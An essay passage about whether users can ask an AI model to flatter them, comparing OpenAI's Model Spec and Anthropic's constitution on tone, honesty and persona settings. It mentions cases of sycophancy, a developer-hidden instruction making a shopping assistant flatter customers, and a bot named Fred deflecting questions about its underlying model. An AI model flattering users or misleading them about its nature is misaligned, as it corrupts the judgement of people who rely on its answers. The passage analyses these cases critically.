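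In the experiment McVerry described, a more conversational style made people trust wrong answers too. Users who pick a friendly personality may likewise trust the assistant more for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were less accurate than the originals, so with models like these, trust could rise while accuracy falls. A developer who tests a personality menu should therefore count how many of the assistant's mistakes users catch under each preset, as well as asking whether they enjoyed the conversation.

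### Choosing to be flattered

Suppose a user writes in the custom instructions, "Always tell me that my work is great." The case for obeying is that the user is an adult who knows what they are asking for. People pay for pleasant fictions all the time, and a company that refuses this one is deciding that it knows better than the user, which may be wrong. As OpenAI acknowledges, a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. Someone who has heard only criticism at work all week may be right that they need praise to finish a draft.

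Praise that a user requests isn't necessarily a lie. In one example from the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies them. OpenAI doesn't count this as lying, because the user has no reason to expect the statistics to be true. The same could apply to someone who asks for a minute of extravagant praise before a job interview.

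The argument against letting users ask for praise is that the instruction stays in effect after the mood in which they wrote it has passed. Three months later, the same user may sincerely ask whether a business plan is good enough to leave a job for. The instruction is still in the model's input, so if the model calls the plan "great", the user can't tell whether that is a judgement or a result of the setting.

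The loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose half of a user's drafts are good, and a candid assistant praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. When this assistant praises a draft, the chance that the draft is good rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

If an assistant praises every draft, its praise leaves the chance that a draft is good at 50%. This does no harm as long as the user remembers the instruction to praise everything. A user who forgets it and reads the praise as if it came from a candid assistant will be far too confident in the bad drafts.

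A user's satisfaction at the time also doesn't show that a style serves them well. People who tried the GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its launch liked it. Someone who rates a reply praising their business plan right after reading it doesn't yet know whether an investor will reject the plan a month later. Someone who keeps a flattering setting because every conversation has been pleasant is also judging it before seeing the consequences. An assistant that always agrees can't tell users anything unwelcome, even if they would later wish they had known it.

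But this argument is weaker than it may seem, because people often knowingly choose a present pleasure, such as dessert, over a later benefit, and we don't usually think somebody should stop them. Flattery is different because it works by changing what the person believes. A user who consents to hearing praise still can't really consent in advance to being wrong about a decision they haven't yet thought of.

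Much of the dispute goes away if the product separates the tone of its praise from its verdict. "I love how much work you've put into this, and the rent alone would eat your profit" is enthusiastic and still gives the user the bad news. OpenAI draws a similar line in another *Model Spec* example, in which a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the usual pattern of five, seven and five syllables. A reply that praises the poem's vivid image without mentioning the syllables counts as a violation. The reply is sycophantic because it leaves out that fact, even if the praise is deserved.

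Some users explicitly want the verdict changed as well as the style. A one-off request, such as for a pep talk or a fan letter from an imaginary admirer, seems harmless because the user remembers asking for it when they read the result. A permanent setting is much harder to defend. If a company allows one at all, the setting should stop applying whenever the user asks a question with money, health or another person at stake, and the assistant should tell the user that it has stopped.

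### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

Developers have withheld some controls from the start. The SteerLM researchers, for instance, proposed requiring users to give an acceptable reason before turning up toxicity. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish general rules on which behaviours users can change.

The October 2026 *Model Spec* updates the chain of command, the ranking that determines which instruction prevails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The levels in the October 2025 version are therefore probably still a fair guide to how OpenAI distinguishes tone from truthfulness, even where the wording has changed.

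| Default behaviour | What could change it in the October 2025 version |
| --- | --- |
| Warmth, a professional tone, a suitable length | An instruction, or just a hint from the context or the user's history |
| Expressing uncertainty | The same |
| Not lying and not flattering | Only an explicit instruction from a user or developer |
| Not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | Nothing |

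A product should not treat a hint about a user's preferences as an explicit instruction. If a user's history suggests they like to hear they are right, the model should not start agreeing with them. OpenAI's reason is that truthfulness shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", whereas an explicit request keeps the change visible.

Expressing uncertainty fits oddly in this order. It is part of an answer's substance, but if the rule is read literally, the model could drop a "probably" just because the user writes casually. The rule against lying gives some protection against this, because it also requires the model to clarify its uncertainty whenever needed.

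The last row of the table limits warmth. OpenAI added this rule in October 2025 at the highest level, and it applies even when the user thinks of the assistant as a companion. A user can ask ChatGPT to be affectionate, but not to become a substitute for friends. The people who built a chatbot daughter or a virtual girlfriend were close to what the rule forbids, and the model has to judge when comfort turns into reliance. Since December 2025, OpenAI has also had separate rules for users aged 13 to 17 that add safeguards to those for adults.

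Users can get a harsh tone more easily than a dishonest one. If a user asks ChatGPT to roast them, OpenAI expects the model to put the request above its ordinary rule against abuse. A request for flattery should also succeed under the October 2025 rules if it is explicit enough. But OpenAI also committed that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customisation and personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level, the lowest in the chain of command. The rule against sycophancy is one level higher. The most natural reading is that this commitment rules out a Flattering preset but still allows a user to ask for flattery in the chat. It is less clear how the commitment applies to custom instructions, which are both a form of customisation and the user's own explicit words.

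OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to make the same commitment but doesn't require it. A developer can also switch off the rule against sycophancy with an explicit instruction. A shopping assistant could therefore flatter customers who can't see the instruction. The argument from respect for choice doesn't support this, because the customers didn't choose it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows users to ask Claude for crude language or blunt, harsh feedback. Users can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of danger. Companies that build on Claude can give it another name and personality.

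The two companies differ more over honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to or deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies, and tells it not to flatter them. OpenAI's October 2025 rule also prohibits white lies by default, but an explicit instruction can override it. Anthropic's standard applies only to sincere statements, so Claude can still write a one-sided speech or play a character. Under this standard, a user could have Claude play an adoring fan, but Claude should still answer a sincere question about a business plan honestly, whatever the user's standing preferences.

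OpenAI and Anthropic set different limits on how a company can hide which model it uses. In an example from the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a developer builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect when asked whether it is based on GPT-4, or to say it doesn't know. OpenAI marks the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as correct, though it warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies. Anthropic allows Claude to keep the underlying model confidential, but not to deny being Claude.

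OpenAI wrote the *Model Spec* mainly for people, as a description of intended behaviour that doesn't depend on how the company trains its models. It ranks instructions, so users and developers can work out in advance which one should prevail. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude and gives it a central part in training. The company uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement about what a particular user would want on reflection. Judgement suits cases like flattery, where the right answer depends on whether the question is sincere, but it makes the result harder for users to predict. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.
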